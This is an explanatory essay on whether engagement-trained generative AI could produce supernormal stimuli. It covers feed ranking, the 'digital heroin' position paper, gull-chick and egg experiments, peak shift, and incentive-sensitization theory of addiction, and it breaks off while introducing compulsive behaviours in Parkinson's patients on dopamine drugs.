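# Can generative AI produce supernormal stimuli, and how could it be detected?

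## The question, the systems and the argument in five steps

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural object for which an animal evolved or learned that response. The term comes from research on animal behaviour, where the usual textbook example is a bird leaving its own egg to sit on an oversized model. To call something supernormal, a researcher needs a natural reference set of ordinary stimuli of the same kind, such as real faces for a drawn face or conversations with people for conversations with a chatbot.

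Writers applied the idea to the internet well before generative AI became a consumer product. *Superstimulus* (2018), a post on the business blog SKMurphy, used "digital heroin" for online experiences that are highly pleasurable, highly addictive and seriously harmful in the long run. At that time, companies mostly chose what to show users from things that people had made. Generative systems can now make a new picture, clip or reply for one person, record the reaction, and adjust the next one. It is an open question whether this lets them produce supernormal stimuli for humans, and whether the result would hold people's attention more strongly than a feed does. If it did, people would also need a way to detect it.

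### How feeds and generators work

A feed is the ranked stream of posts or clips that a person sees on opening an app such as TikTok or Instagram. Typically, a quick filter first cuts a pool of many millions of items to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to watch each candidate to the end, like it, comment or share. A formula combines those estimates into one score, the app shows the items with the highest scores, and the user's behaviour becomes training data for the next round. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) identifies engagement or time spent as the usual target of this ranking. Engagement here means recorded time, clicks, replies and return visits. The paper also notes that the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to let users turn off personalized recommendations. In principle, this lets researchers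 compare a personalized feed with one drawn from the same pool but not ranked for the individual user.

A feed can only select from clips that already exist, so if nobody has made the clip that would hold a given viewer longest, the feed cannot show it. Creators study their own statistics and make more of what worked, which shifts the pool of clips toward whatever holds attention, but this process depends on people and takes days or weeks.

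A generative model makes the item itself. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until its outputs resemble a large collection of examples. A language model then writes by computing a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picking one, and repeating. Many image and video generators produce a compressed version first. AI Engineer's *Generative media* explains that the model generates arrays of learned features, which a separate decoder turns into pixels or sound. In AI Engineer's account of a 2026 conference, the researcher Sander Dieleman puts the reduction in size for video at roughly a hundredfold in many cases. Smaller arrays take less computation for each second of footage, which would be necessary for generating video while a viewer waits.

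A generic model has no information about the person using it. The think tank ICLE lists the ways to add this information: fine-tuning (further training on new data), standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation, retrieved documents, and the accumulated conversation history. Only fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. A company can therefore use per-user generation, making new content for one user from a model of that user's responses, without training a separate generator for each customer. According to CDT's *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized* (2025), developers have begun to argue that personalization will make their products more helpful, reliable and appealing.

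### Training either one on engagement

A feed needs little added, since it is already built to predict engagement. A generator needs a reward model, a second model that predicts a score such as a click or an approval. The company shows users some outputs, logs what they do, and trains the reward model on those logs. It then adjusts the generator so that its outputs get higher predicted scores, releases the new version, and collects new logs.

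Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, explained in 2025 why this might matter so much, as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame*. He called human creators plus a ranking algorithm "a very, very poor optimizer". But a video generator is differentiable, which means engineers can calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would change the output. They can then use gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting all the parameters in the direction that improves a score, such as engagement, ad clicks or the dilation of a viewer's pupils. Karpathy added that rewriting the prompts without changing the parameters might be effective enough. Researchers already use prompts of roughly this kind. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), a study of the gap between what AI prefers and what users engage with, one prompt instructs a language model to write an answer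 for a question-and-answer site at a specified "target virality level".

Karpathy's argument has a gap, though, because the chain is differentiable only as far as the screen. Nobody can calculate how a viewer's attention would change with each pixel, so the gradient has to run through the reward model, which was trained on items people have already seen. Its predictions may be poor for anything far outside that range, which is where a supernormal stimulus would lie. A company could skip the gradient and learn from live reactions by trial and error, but each trial takes some seconds of a real person's attention, and the signal is noisy. The Algorithmic Bridge goes much further than Karpathy, claiming without any measurement that a dedicated network could make something 10 or 100 times more addictive than anything now imaginable.

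### The reward circuitry

Discussions of addictive media usually turn to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward circuitry. This circuitry is a set of connected regions that help an animal learn what is worth pursuing and then pursue it. Neurons in the midbrain release dopamine into the striatum (a structure deep in the brain that includes the nucleus accumbens) and the prefrontal cortex. Many of these neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Once a cue reliably predicts the reward, much of the firing shifts to the cue, so the sound of a notification can come to matter as much as the message. Meals and jokes also engage this system, so activity in it is not by itself a sign of addiction, nor is it a measure of pleasure. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* connects repeated checking of feeds to a steady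 supply of new, salient signals with unpredictable rewards.

### The "digital heroin" paper

Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025) state the worry most clearly in *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, a paper whose full title warns of "digital heroin". They argue that a model that can produce content within seconds of a person's reaction can tailor each output to that person in real time. If the company behind it profits from engagement, they expect compulsive consumption on an unprecedented scale, with adolescents at particular risk. They draw on clinical observations of social media addiction and neuroscientific studies of dopamine, and they call for government oversight like that for addictive substances, especially for minors.

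Brunelle's *NeurIPS 2025*, a set of notes from the conference where the team presented the paper, describes the mechanism and the proposed remedies. The system shows a video, registers the reaction and adjusts. In Brunelle's paraphrase of the talk, addiction is an optimizer's shortcut to maximizing engagement. The speaker proposed a legal label, "Designated Addictive System", for services whose primary function is to maximize engagement. A company running one would have to submit a safety case before launch and undergo regular public audits afterwards. Possible safeguards included turning off autoplay and infinite scroll, enforced breaks, limited access for children, and penalties tied to revenue. The talk also called for benchmarks of addiction risk, which implies that no accepted test exists.

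The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, opened a track for such papers that year. *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, by the track's chairs, Engelhardt and Rudin (2025), describes it as a place to discuss how the field's methods affect science and the world. Iglesias writes that the team worked in a personal capacity and that the conference selected the paper for an oral presentation. Selection shows that reviewers found the case worth debating, but it doesn't make up for the lack of measurements. The abstract is also worded somewhat more strongly than the evidence supports: real-time generation first "has the potential" to become addictive, and two sentences later it "will fuel" compulsive consumption. The comparison with drugs needs care too, because heroin reaches its receptors through the bloodstream whatever the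 user thinks of the experience, while a video has to work through the eyes and ears and can bore the viewer.

Others have made similar arguments. MIT Media Lab's *We need to prepare for addictive intelligence* concerns AI companions and quotes a warning from OpenAI's chief technology officer that AI could be "extremely addictive". *Brainrot* (2026) treats addiction as an overlooked AI risk and observes that most proposals to curb social media addiction leave out AI services. Descriptions of the evidence differ. The journal abstract of *Big tech, the state, or you?* (Stahl, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which is the safer guide, says the evidence that generative AI has harmful addictive properties is preliminary. *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (Claims Journal, 2026), a commentary apparently by the same team, calls the evidence strong but acknowledges that the science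 is unsettled and that some researchers prefer the term "problematic use".

### Five premises

"Digital heroin" packs several claims into two words. Unpacked, the argument needs five premises:

1. **Some human responses keep rising beyond the range that ordinary stimuli cover.** If a response levels off at the top of the natural range, there is nothing further to exploit.
2. **Repeated exposure can turn a strong response into compulsive use in some people.** Compulsive use is use that persists despite harm and the user's own wish to stop or cut down.
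3. **A generator guided by feedback can find stimuli beyond that range.** The feedback may be clicks, viewing time, ratings or the predictions of a reward model.
4. **Per-user generation pulls harder than selection.** The fair comparison is with a good feed that draws on a very large pool, because that is what people already have.
5. **Training on engagement moves systems that way even if nobody intends it.** The optimization raises engagement partly by raising compulsive use, because the logged numbers do not separate the two.

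Some of these premises make very different claims, as a little notation shows. Let R(x) be the strength of one person's response to an item x, and let N be the natural reference set. The premise about rising responses holds if R(x), for some artificial x, exceeds the highest value of R in N. That is a claim about people, and its truth doesn't depend on whether computers exist. The premise about generators requires that a search procedure that uses only logged behaviour actually find such an x. The premise about per-user generation compares the best item a generator can make for this person with the best item a feed can find, and both could lie inside the natural range.

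Evidence for one premise therefore gives little support to the others. A drawn face with enlarged eyes might hold a viewer's gaze longer than any real face without disrupting anyone's sleep or work. Ordinary rewards on an unpredictable schedule may be enough to produce compulsion, without an extraordinary stimulus. A generator might find a picture that works on nearly everyone, so that tailoring it to one user adds nothing. Generation might also beat selection simply by serving hobbies too obscure for human creators to cover. Training on engagement could push a product toward compulsive use through notifications and timing alone. It could also push the other way, if people who feel trapped by an app tend to delete it and the company trains on retention over years. The only strict dependence is that a generator cannot find stimuli beyond the natural range that work better than natural ones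 unless people respond more strongly to some of them.

The full "digital heroin" conclusion needs all five premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it held, would have to give the whole argument about 33 percent. A weaker conclusion, that we should worry about a chatbot some users cannot stop using, requires only that exposure can produce compulsive use and that engagement training favours it. That worry would remain even if feeds were shown to be just as compelling as generators.

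A product's success doesn't settle whether generative AI can produce supernormal stimuli, though commentators often treat it as if it did. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) distinguishes the volume of AI content from its appeal. As evidence of appeal, it cites a YouTube channel with 600,000 subscribers in 2025, individual videos with 20 million views, and several studies in which people rated AI-generated work above human work. But human-made videos often reach 20 million views, so the channel is well within the natural range. The human works in a study's sample are also much easier to beat than the best that people have made. An app can also succeed because it is free, new or useful, or because of its interface. CFG notes that suggested prompts and recommended follow-up questions make it easier to continue a conversation, whatever the quality of the replies. Generated content also isn't always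 generated for one user. OpenAI's Sora app, for instance, put AI-made clips into a feed.

Popularity is equally weak evidence of compulsion. Wilkins (2026), in *Major Study Finds That the Internet, With All Its Intentionally Addictive Features*, reports an estimate from the journal *Lancet Psychiatry* that over 10 percent of the world's population has problematic internet use, which includes gambling, spending and gaming as well as scrolling. Most people who go online every day are still outside that category. A product can also be compulsive for some users without being popular. A companion app with 50,000 users could have a few thousand who want to stop and cannot, but it would never appear near the top of a download chart.

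## What makes a stimulus supernormal

The first premise of the "digital heroin" argument is that some responses keep increasing as stimuli go beyond the ordinary range. Researchers have found such responses in birds, fish, frogs and insects. In the most famous case, which involves gull chicks and a painted stick, the size of the effect depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the comparison.

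### Gull chicks and the red rod

A herring gull chick begs by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch on the lower half. The parent responds by regurgitating food. The ornithologist Friedrich Goethe tested the patch's effect by showing chicks two stuffed gull heads, one in natural colours and one with the patch painted yellow. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) reports that two chicks from the nest pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the head without one. The zoologist Niko Tinbergen suggested trying other colours and moving the patch.

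Tinbergen's group showed newly hatched gull chicks a series of model heads, each slightly modified, and he and his colleague Perdeck described the results in 1950. Models with a long, narrow bill drew extra pecks. The most effective model was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, though it didn't look like a gull.

In Tinbergen's original colour data, chicks pecked more at a head with a black patch than at one with a red patch. He attributed this to having shown the red-patched head more often than the others, and he adjusted the numbers. According to *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, a blog that carries the text of a news report on the affair, he was open about the correction at first but had stopped mentioning it by his books of 1951 and 1953. In a historical study, the biologist Carel ten Cate found that Tinbergen's later accounts increasingly departed from the original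 data (abstract reprinted in Machteld, 2013).

To check whether the correction was justified, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues built replicas of the original models and ran the experiment in two ways (*Tinbergen revisited*, 2009). When they showed the red-patched head more often than the rest, as Tinbergen had done, red again failed to come first. When they showed all the heads equally often, red won and the order of the other colours stayed the same. The extra showings had made the chicks lose interest in the red-patched head more than in the others. Tinbergen had guessed correctly why red lost, although he later described an experiment he never carried out.

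That replication concerns the colour of an ordinary patch, so it leaves open whether the rod beats a gull's head. Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test this statistically. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) did, using a closely related species on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. Ross-Smith hatched eggs in an incubator and tested the chicks when most were about a day old. Each chick saw a red rod 3 mm thick for 30 seconds and a flat card model of an adult's head for 30 seconds, as well as other models that differed between experiments.

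| Other models in the experiment | Chicks | Mean pecks at the rod | Mean pecks at the card head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A card head drawn from below | 31 | 21.7 | 17.1 |
| Card heads with one feature of the rod added | 22 | 20.9 | 10.4 |
| Card heads with three features of the rod added | 22 | 22.0 | 20.1 |

The chicks pecked at the rod at nearly the same rate in each experiment, but their pecking rate for the plain head almost doubled from one experiment to another. As a result, one group pecked at the rod about twice as often as at the head, another pecked at it about a quarter more often, and in the third the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing a series of highly attractive models made the chicks peck more in general. Tinbergen had warned about such after-effects, since an animal still excited by a strong dummy can respond more to a weak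 one.

Ross-Smith also tested the rod's features one at a time. Adding white stripes to the card head added 6.7 pecks, making the bill red added 3.5, and making it longer or thinner added almost nothing. The four increases sum to 10.9, very close to the rod's total advantage of 10.5 in that experiment. Tinbergen called this pattern heterogeneous summation, meaning that separate features each add their share to one response. It suggests that combining several mild exaggerations can produce a strong stimulus. But the chicks soon reached a ceiling, because a head with a long, red, striped bill drew as many pecks as the rod.

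Exaggerating a single feature also had its limits. Among rods from 1 to 12 mm thick, those of 3 to 4.5 mm drew the most pecks. The best thickness varies among gulls. Ross-Smith cites a 1962 study by Hailman in which laughing gull chicks favoured a diameter of 9 mm.

### Eggs and cuckoos

Several birds, including herring gulls, oystercatchers and greylag geese, show supernormal responses to eggs of particular sizes or colours. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, studied this in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling in the 1950s and 1960s. He and his students swapped real eggs for fakes, including square and giant ones, and decorated about 200 with different patterns. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* reports that the birds cared about shape and size but took little notice of colour or speckles.

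Earlier tests that Tinbergen describes mostly agree. Herring gulls accepted blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally, but they threw red objects out of the nest. When Tinbergen offered a gull a red egg of normal shape, the shape released sitting and the colour released pecking, so the gull repeatedly began to sit down and then pecked at the egg instead. The same object can therefore be a strong stimulus for one response and a bad one for another, so it makes little sense to call an object supernormal without naming the response.

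Cuckoo chicks show that exaggerated stimuli can arise without an experimenter. A young cuckoo's large, colourful mouth and intense begging calls stimulate its foster parents more than their own chicks do, though Ross-Smith notes that one study disputes this. Chicks that begged more effectively got more food, so over many generations effective signals could evolve without any cuckoo understanding the host's nervous system. The harm is also much clearer than with the rod, because the foster parents spend a season raising another species, whereas a chick responding to the rod wastes some energy.

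### Why responses overshoot

An open-ended preference is a preference for more of something, with no built-in upper limit. Suppose a bird's eggs range from 60 to 80 mm in length, and the larger ones are more likely to hatch. A bird that prefers the largest egg available and a bird that prefers eggs of exactly 80 mm will make nearly the same choices in every nest, so natural selection can't favor one over the other. Their choices differ clearly only when they are offered an egg well outside the natural range, such as one of 160 mm. The core argument of *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (Staddon, 1975) is that selection never penalized responses to stimuli that did not occur.

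The argument explains why supernormal responses can exist, but it doesn't guarantee that a given response will keep rising. Beyond the natural range, the response depends on how the nervous system happens to work, and it could just as well level off or fall, as it does with rod thickness. Sometimes, though, the untested preference is real and specific. In one group of frogs, males of a single species add a suffix to their mating call. Ross-Smith cites a study in which females of a related species also preferred calls with the suffix, although their own males never produce it.

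Another explanation is that the preference comes from a different part of the animal's life. Females of several fish species prefer red mates whether or not their own males are red, perhaps because red also marks nutritious food. Ross-Smith finds some support for a similar account of the rod. White stripes were its strongest feature, and no gull has a bill with three white stripes, but young gulls eat reddish, segmented worms. In earlier work that she cites, chicks peeped at models of heads but stayed mostly quiet while pecking hard at rods, as if the rods were food. If so, the adult's bill may be the wrong comparison, and the rod would be supernormal only if chicks responded to it more strongly than to a worm.

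### Peak shift

Learning can also produce an overshoot. In a peak-shift experiment, an animal gets a reward for responding to one stimulus but not for responding to a nearby one on the same scale, such as a slightly different shade of colour. Afterwards, the animal often responds most strongly to a stimulus it has never seen, which lies beyond the rewarded one in the direction away from the unrewarded one.

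A standard explanation uses two overlapping curves. Training builds a hill of excitation around the rewarded value and a hill of inhibition around the unrewarded one, and the response follows the difference. Suppose that the excitation has height 1 and is centred at 10, the inhibition has height 0.6 and is centred at 8, and both are bell curves with a standard deviation of 2. The net response to a stimulus x is then

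exp(−(x − 10)²/8) − 0.6 × exp(−(x − 8)²/8).

At the rewarded value of 10, excitation is 1 and inhibition is 0.36, so the net response is 0.64. Just above 10, excitation falls slowly while inhibition falls quickly, so the net response rises, peaking at about 0.70 near 10.7. The animal therefore responds about 10 percent more strongly to a stimulus it has never encountered than to the one that was rewarded.

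However, exaggeration strengthens the response only up to a point. Beyond about 11.4, the net response is weaker than it is to the original, and at 12 it is down to 0.53. A search that keeps moving in the same direction would soon pass the best point.

Peak shift matters for people because much of what they respond to is learned. Someone who has found warm replies rewarding and cold ones unpleasant might prefer replies slightly warmer than any they have received. Ross-Smith treats innate supernormal responses and peak shift as parts of a continuum, and notes that peak shift can only exaggerate existing traits.

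Learning can also make an animal harder to fool. In experiments by Seitz that Tinbergen describes, a male cichlid (a small tropical fish) raised alone would court a silvery ball, but males raised among their own kind never courted any dummy, however lifelike. Among Ross-Smith's wild-reared gulls, heavier and presumably older chicks pecked more at real heads and less at flat ones. Years of real conversation could therefore make adults more drawn to exaggerated warmth or better at detecting fake warmth, and the animal studies don't show which effect is larger.

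### From gulls to people

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett made the best-known case that people are in a similar position to these animals. In *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), she writes that animals mostly encounter such stimuli when experimenters build them, while humans make their own, "from candy to pornography, from stuffed animals to atomic bombs". Her article "Supernormal stimuli" in *The Scientist* applies the idea to human instincts for food, sex and territory, and connects it with war and poor health. She thinks recognizing a supernormal stimulus is the most important step toward resisting it.

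One objection is that this explains anything people like. For almost any popular product, a writer can find some ancient instinct that it exaggerates. The writer could say that novels exaggerate gossip, football exaggerates hunting, and gardens exaggerate fertile land. If people had loved something else instead of football, the writer could have explained that too. Erasmatazz's *Supernormal Stimuli*, a page on Barrett's book, shows how easily the idea is extended, moving from the peacock's tail to expensive watches. But a living peacock's tail is within the natural range for peahens, so it isn't supernormal for them. An artificially lengthened tail would be a candidate, since female widowbirds prefer males whose tails an experimenter has extended.

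The objection is a good one against the longer list. It is hard to say which response an atomic bomb is supposed to strengthen, or how anyone would measure it. It has much less force against the gull experiments, where the chicks could have ignored the rod. There is some narrower evidence on people, too. Ross-Smith cites a 2006 study by Costa and Corazza for a human preference for exaggerated physical features. A claim about a human product could be equally testable if it met four conditions:

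1. It names a response and says how to measure it.
2. It specifies the natural reference set.
3. The response is stronger than the response to the best member of that set.
4. Responding costs the responder something.

The response has to be specific because different measures can give conflicting results. People can want something more without enjoying it more, and a picture that makes a neuron fire unusually strongly might not hold anyone's attention for long.

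The artificial object must be compared with the best member of the set because some members draw stronger responses than others. In one of Ross-Smith's experiments, model heads with a small, blurred or otherwise unimpressive patch drew about 14 to 16 pecks, while heads with a medium or large one drew about 18. An artificial object could therefore seem supernormal next to the weakest natural example, even if it drew no stronger a response than a good one.

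A stimulus needs to meet only the first three conditions to be supernormal. The cost condition separates harmless cases from those that are a reason for concern. One of Barrett's examples in The Scientist meets it. Researchers put small pointed caps on runt male chickadees, and females chose these males over fitter ones without caps.

### Sweets, pornography, novels and kind chatbots

Whether sweets count as supernormal depends on which natural foods they are compared with. If the response is how much a person eats in one sitting and the comparison is with fruit, many sweets would probably qualify. But honey is also natural, and it is about four-fifths sugar. A boiled sweet is not much sweeter than honey, and its main advantage may be that it is easier to get. Chocolate is a better candidate because it combines a lot of sugar with a lot of fat, which few wild foods do. Sweets can damage teeth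 and cause weight gain, depending on how much a person eats.

Whether pornography is a supernormal stimulus depends on whether we assess a single picture or a supply of them. A single picture probably arouses most people less than a willing partner in the same room, so it would fail the third condition. But an hour online can show a viewer more unfamiliar people than someone in a small community would have met in a lifetime. If novelty strengthens the response, the sequence could exceed the natural range even though no single picture does. Measuring how arousal or viewing time changes over a session would test this. The cost condition would hold for only some users.

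A very good novel might hold someone's attention for ten hours, longer than any story a neighbour would tell. It could well satisfy the first three conditions if the reference set is ordinary talk. It usually fails the fourth, since a novel ends, most readers lose at most a night's sleep, and they are glad they read it.

For a chatbot that is always kind, the response to measure might be how much a person confides in it, or how often they return when upset. The natural reference set is conversation with people, and the best member is a conversation with a close friend on a good day, which is much harder to beat than one with a distracted colleague. People might confide more in the chatbot because it is available at three in the morning and won't tell anyone they know, rather than because it is kind. An experimenter would therefore need to vary the kindness while keeping availability and privacy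 the same. The harm could be lost sleep or neglected friendships.

How strongly a user responds also depends on their own state. Tinbergen points out that an animal with very high internal motivation will respond to almost anything that meets the minimum requirements for a response, and gives the example of a captive robin that mated with a dead companion. That doesn't make the dead robin a supernormal stimulus. Similarly, a very lonely person's attachment to a chatbot could result from their lack of company rather than from anything exceptional about the chatbot. Comparing lonely users with people who have plenty of company would help distinguish these explanations.

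### When the comparison is culture

Some human responses have no obvious natural reference set. For example, there were no fifteen-second videos while humans were evolving. A researcher could compare these videos with the nearest ancestral activity, perhaps watching other people in a village, but cinema and television would probably have counted as supernormal by that standard long before generative AI existed. We would therefore learn something about people from the comparison, but very little about what AI adds.

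The alternative is to compare generated items with things that people have already made, such as the best short videos by human creators. This fits the definition because the natural object can be one that people learned to respond to, and viewers learned their tastes from those videos. Human-made videos are also harder to surpass, because creators have spent years copying whatever held attention, and the best of their work may already provoke a much stronger response than anything in our ancestors' environment. An AI-generated stimulus could therefore be supernormal compared with village life but ordinary compared with YouTube, so a headline that omitted the reference set would be misleading.

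A cultural reference set also changes over time. Once a generated video becomes popular, people grow used to it and other creators imitate it, so ordinary videos may match it a year later. Researchers can fix the set at a date, for instance by using the thousand most-watched human-made clips in a category before a given generator came out. They would also need to include each participant's own favourites, since a keen angler may prefer a clip to the global top thousand simply because it is about fishing.

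## Wanting, liking and incentive sensitization

A gull chick that pecks eagerly at a red rod for thirty seconds responds strongly but has no lasting problem. The "digital heroin" argument also requires that repeated exposure can turn a strong response into compulsive use, at least in some people. The most relevant theory comes from drug research and depends on a distinction between wanting a thing and enjoying it.

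### The theory

For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people start taking drugs for pleasure and keep taking them to avoid withdrawal. This doesn't fully explain addiction to nicotine, which isn't strongly pleasurable, or to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. It also doesn't explain why people often relapse months after detoxification, when there is no withdrawal left to avoid.

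The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed a different explanation, incentive-sensitization theory, in *The neural basis of drug craving* (1993). The theory distinguishes wanting, or incentive salience, which is the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue that signals it, from liking, which is the pleasure a person feels when the reward arrives. On their account, the dopamine pathway from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens produces wanting, while other circuits produce liking. In some people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine pathway more reactive, which causes a lasting increase in wanting called sensitization. It does not strengthen the liking circuits, so a cue such as the sight of a syringe triggers more and more wanting even though the drug gives no more pleasure than before.

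A sensitized person craves the drug in bursts rather than all day. Robinson and Berridge (2024) explain in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that the system overreacts when the person meets a cue or vividly imagines taking the drug. Stress and excitement make the bursts stronger. Sensitization depends on the pattern of use as well as the amount. Rats that take cocaine in short binges with pauses between them become more sensitized than rats with continuous access for six hours or more a day. People also check their phones in short bursts, but this similarity alone doesn't show that checking causes sensitization.

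The theory applies only to vulnerable people, and susceptibility depends on genes, sex, hormones and past stress, among other things. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that under 4 percent of patients who receive opioids for pain develop problematic use. They think many heavy users never become sensitized, which would help explain why many people who abuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

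### Experiments that separate wanting from liking

Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human infants do. Berridge and his colleagues used these reactions to measure liking. They found that drugs that block dopamine did not reduce the lip-licking. They had expected a reduction, since most researchers then believed that dopamine caused pleasure.

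The team then used a neurotoxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in two parts of the striatum. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of it never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But they still licked their lips normally when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste after taste-aversion training, so the lip-licking wasn't just a fixed reflex. Stimulating the dopamine system in other rats made them pursue and eat more food without showing any more signs of liking it.

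The most extreme separation of wanting from liking came from an experiment with a metal rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after touching it once or twice. Researchers activated part of the amygdala, a region that can recruit the wanting circuitry, whenever a rat encountered the rod. These rats kept returning to touch it, and climbed over a barrier to do so. When the same stimulation was paired with either sugar or cocaine instead, rats pursued the paired reward and ignored the other. This shows that wanting can exist without any pleasure, although it took direct brain stimulation to produce this effect.

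Lip-licking is an indirect measure of pleasure, so the human evidence matters. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce people's reported wanting for rewards but not their liking. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal pleasure ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about such rewards. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking stayed high and stable. The theory predicts this pattern, but a study of this kind cannot rule out other causes, such as changes in the drinkers' lives.

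People can also want something without knowing it. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more, so a questionnaire about craving would not have detected this wanting.

Robinson and Berridge have held since 1993 that the theory requires only the gap between wanting and liking to grow. A person who still enjoys an app could therefore be sensitized to it. Some critics have assumed that liking has to fall, and Robinson and Berridge accept part of the blame, because a diagram in the 1993 paper showed liking in decline. The same paper also allowed for liking to stay the same.

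### A formula for wanting

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, describe how a cue can suddenly become more attractive without any new learning. A cue first acquires a learned value, V, because a reward follows it. In their simulation, the value after t pairings is

V(t) = A × (1 − exp(−t/τ)),

where A is the level at which learning flattens out and τ sets how quickly it gets there. When the cue appears again, the animal's current state rescales this value:

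wanting = κ × V.

The factor κ (kappa) represents states such as hunger, intoxication or sensitization. At κ = 1, the cue's pull equals its learned value. Hunger raises κ for a food cue above 1, and a full meal lowers it below 1.

Zhang and colleagues use A = 1.3 and τ = 3. After ten pairings, V is 1.25, and an eleventh would raise it only to 1.27, so learning is almost complete. If a drug now raises κ to 4, the next time the cue appears its pull jumps to about 5.0. If the drug wears off but sensitization leaves κ at 2, the pull settles at about 2.5, twice its original strength. The pleasure of the reward doesn't have to change.

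Multiplying by a positive number can't turn an aversion into a desire, so for those cases a second version of the model defines wanting as V + log κ. With natural logarithms and κ = 5, wanting for a cue with a learned value of −1.25 would be about 0.36. The researchers tested such a reversal in rats. They taught the rats that one tone preceded a salt solution three times as salty as seawater and another preceded sugar. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, fired strongly only for the sugar tone. They then used drugs to give the rats a salt appetite, which the rats had never experienced. When they played the tones again, the same region responded to the salt tone at least as strongly as to the sugar tone, before the rats had tasted any salt in the new state.

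Salt appetite increases liking as well as wanting, so that experiment can't separate them. Another experiment played rats two tones in succession, then gave them sugar. The first tone was the most informative because it predicted everything that came after, but the rats approached the sugar dish much more during the second. Normally, the neurons responded most to the first tone. After repeated amphetamine doses and a month's wait, the response shifted toward the second tone, while the response to the sugar didn't change. The shift appeared the first time the rats heard the tones after sensitization.

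The model fits these results, but it is very flexible. Researchers can choose between multiplying and adding, and have to infer κ from behaviour or brain activity. The model also doesn't specify how many exposures raise κ, or by how much, so we can't use it to predict whether an app could raise κ. Zhang and colleagues call it an incremental step. *Craving money?* has since adapted κ to model craving for gambling cues.

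The formula also shows why engagement data are ambiguous. If a user opens an app twice as often as before, V may have risen because the content improved, or κ may have risen because the user became more reactive, and the log would look the same in both cases.

### Rival explanations

According to opponent-process theory, a drug first produces a pleasant state, and the brain counteracts it with an unpleasant one. With repeated use, the unpleasant state grows stronger and lasts longer, so people take the drug mainly for relief. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for relief, but they argue that if this explained addiction, it should end once the distress is gone, yet people relapse long after withdrawal has passed. In one study of cocaine users, withdrawal was modest, and researchers found no lasting mood disruption over 28 days. Withdrawal may also make drug cues more attractive,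 in which case it would drive drug use partly by increasing wanting.

Habit theories hold that repeated drug taking becomes automatic. A smoker who always lights a cigarette after eating may do so without noticing. Robinson and Berridge object that such habits take over when people are distracted, whereas someone with an addiction may have to find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a purchase, often in new circumstances. This objection is good for illegal drugs but much weaker for phones, because opening an app takes one tap and people can do it while thinking about something else. Habit could therefore explain a good deal of phone use that would look like wanting in a usage log. Moving the icon or adding a delay could help separate the two, since a person acting purely from habit should often give up, while someone with a strong urge should keep trying.

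A third group of theories emphasizes impaired self-control, especially changes in the prefrontal cortex. Robinson and Berridge have long accepted that such impairments contribute, but they argue that the urge comes first and self-control's role is only to restrain it. The two accounts are compatible. *The Impaired Response Inhibition and Salience Attribution Model of Drug Addiction* (Ceceli, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews a current model that includes both.

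Some theorists deny that addiction is compulsive, because people with addictions can often resist and do respond to incentives. Robinson and Berridge answer that a person can be able to resist a compulsion on each occasion and still eventually give in. If someone encounters 100 cues in a week and has an independent 99 percent chance of resisting each one, the chance of resisting them all is about 37 percent. The risk of giving in therefore depends heavily on the number of cues, and a phone can deliver 100 notifications in a day.

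Researchers dispute whether incentive sensitization explains heroin addiction. Critics point to brain scans in which 50 mg of the drug gave addicted people a euphoric high but had no measurable effect on dopamine in the striatum. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, respond that these people were taking methadone and were scanned a day after their last dose, when tolerance could have hidden any sensitization. In a different study, morphine changed the scan signal by 8 to 9 percent in healthy people. Because the method is so insensitive, that change may reflect a roughly fivefold increase in dopamine. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory. If "digital heroin" is meant to suggest a shared dopamine mechanism, cocaine would therefore be a safer comparison.

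### Gambling and shopping in Parkinson's disease

The strongest human evidence that dopamine can drive compulsive behaviour beyond drug taking comes from a side effect of treatments for Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Some patients on these drugs start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively.

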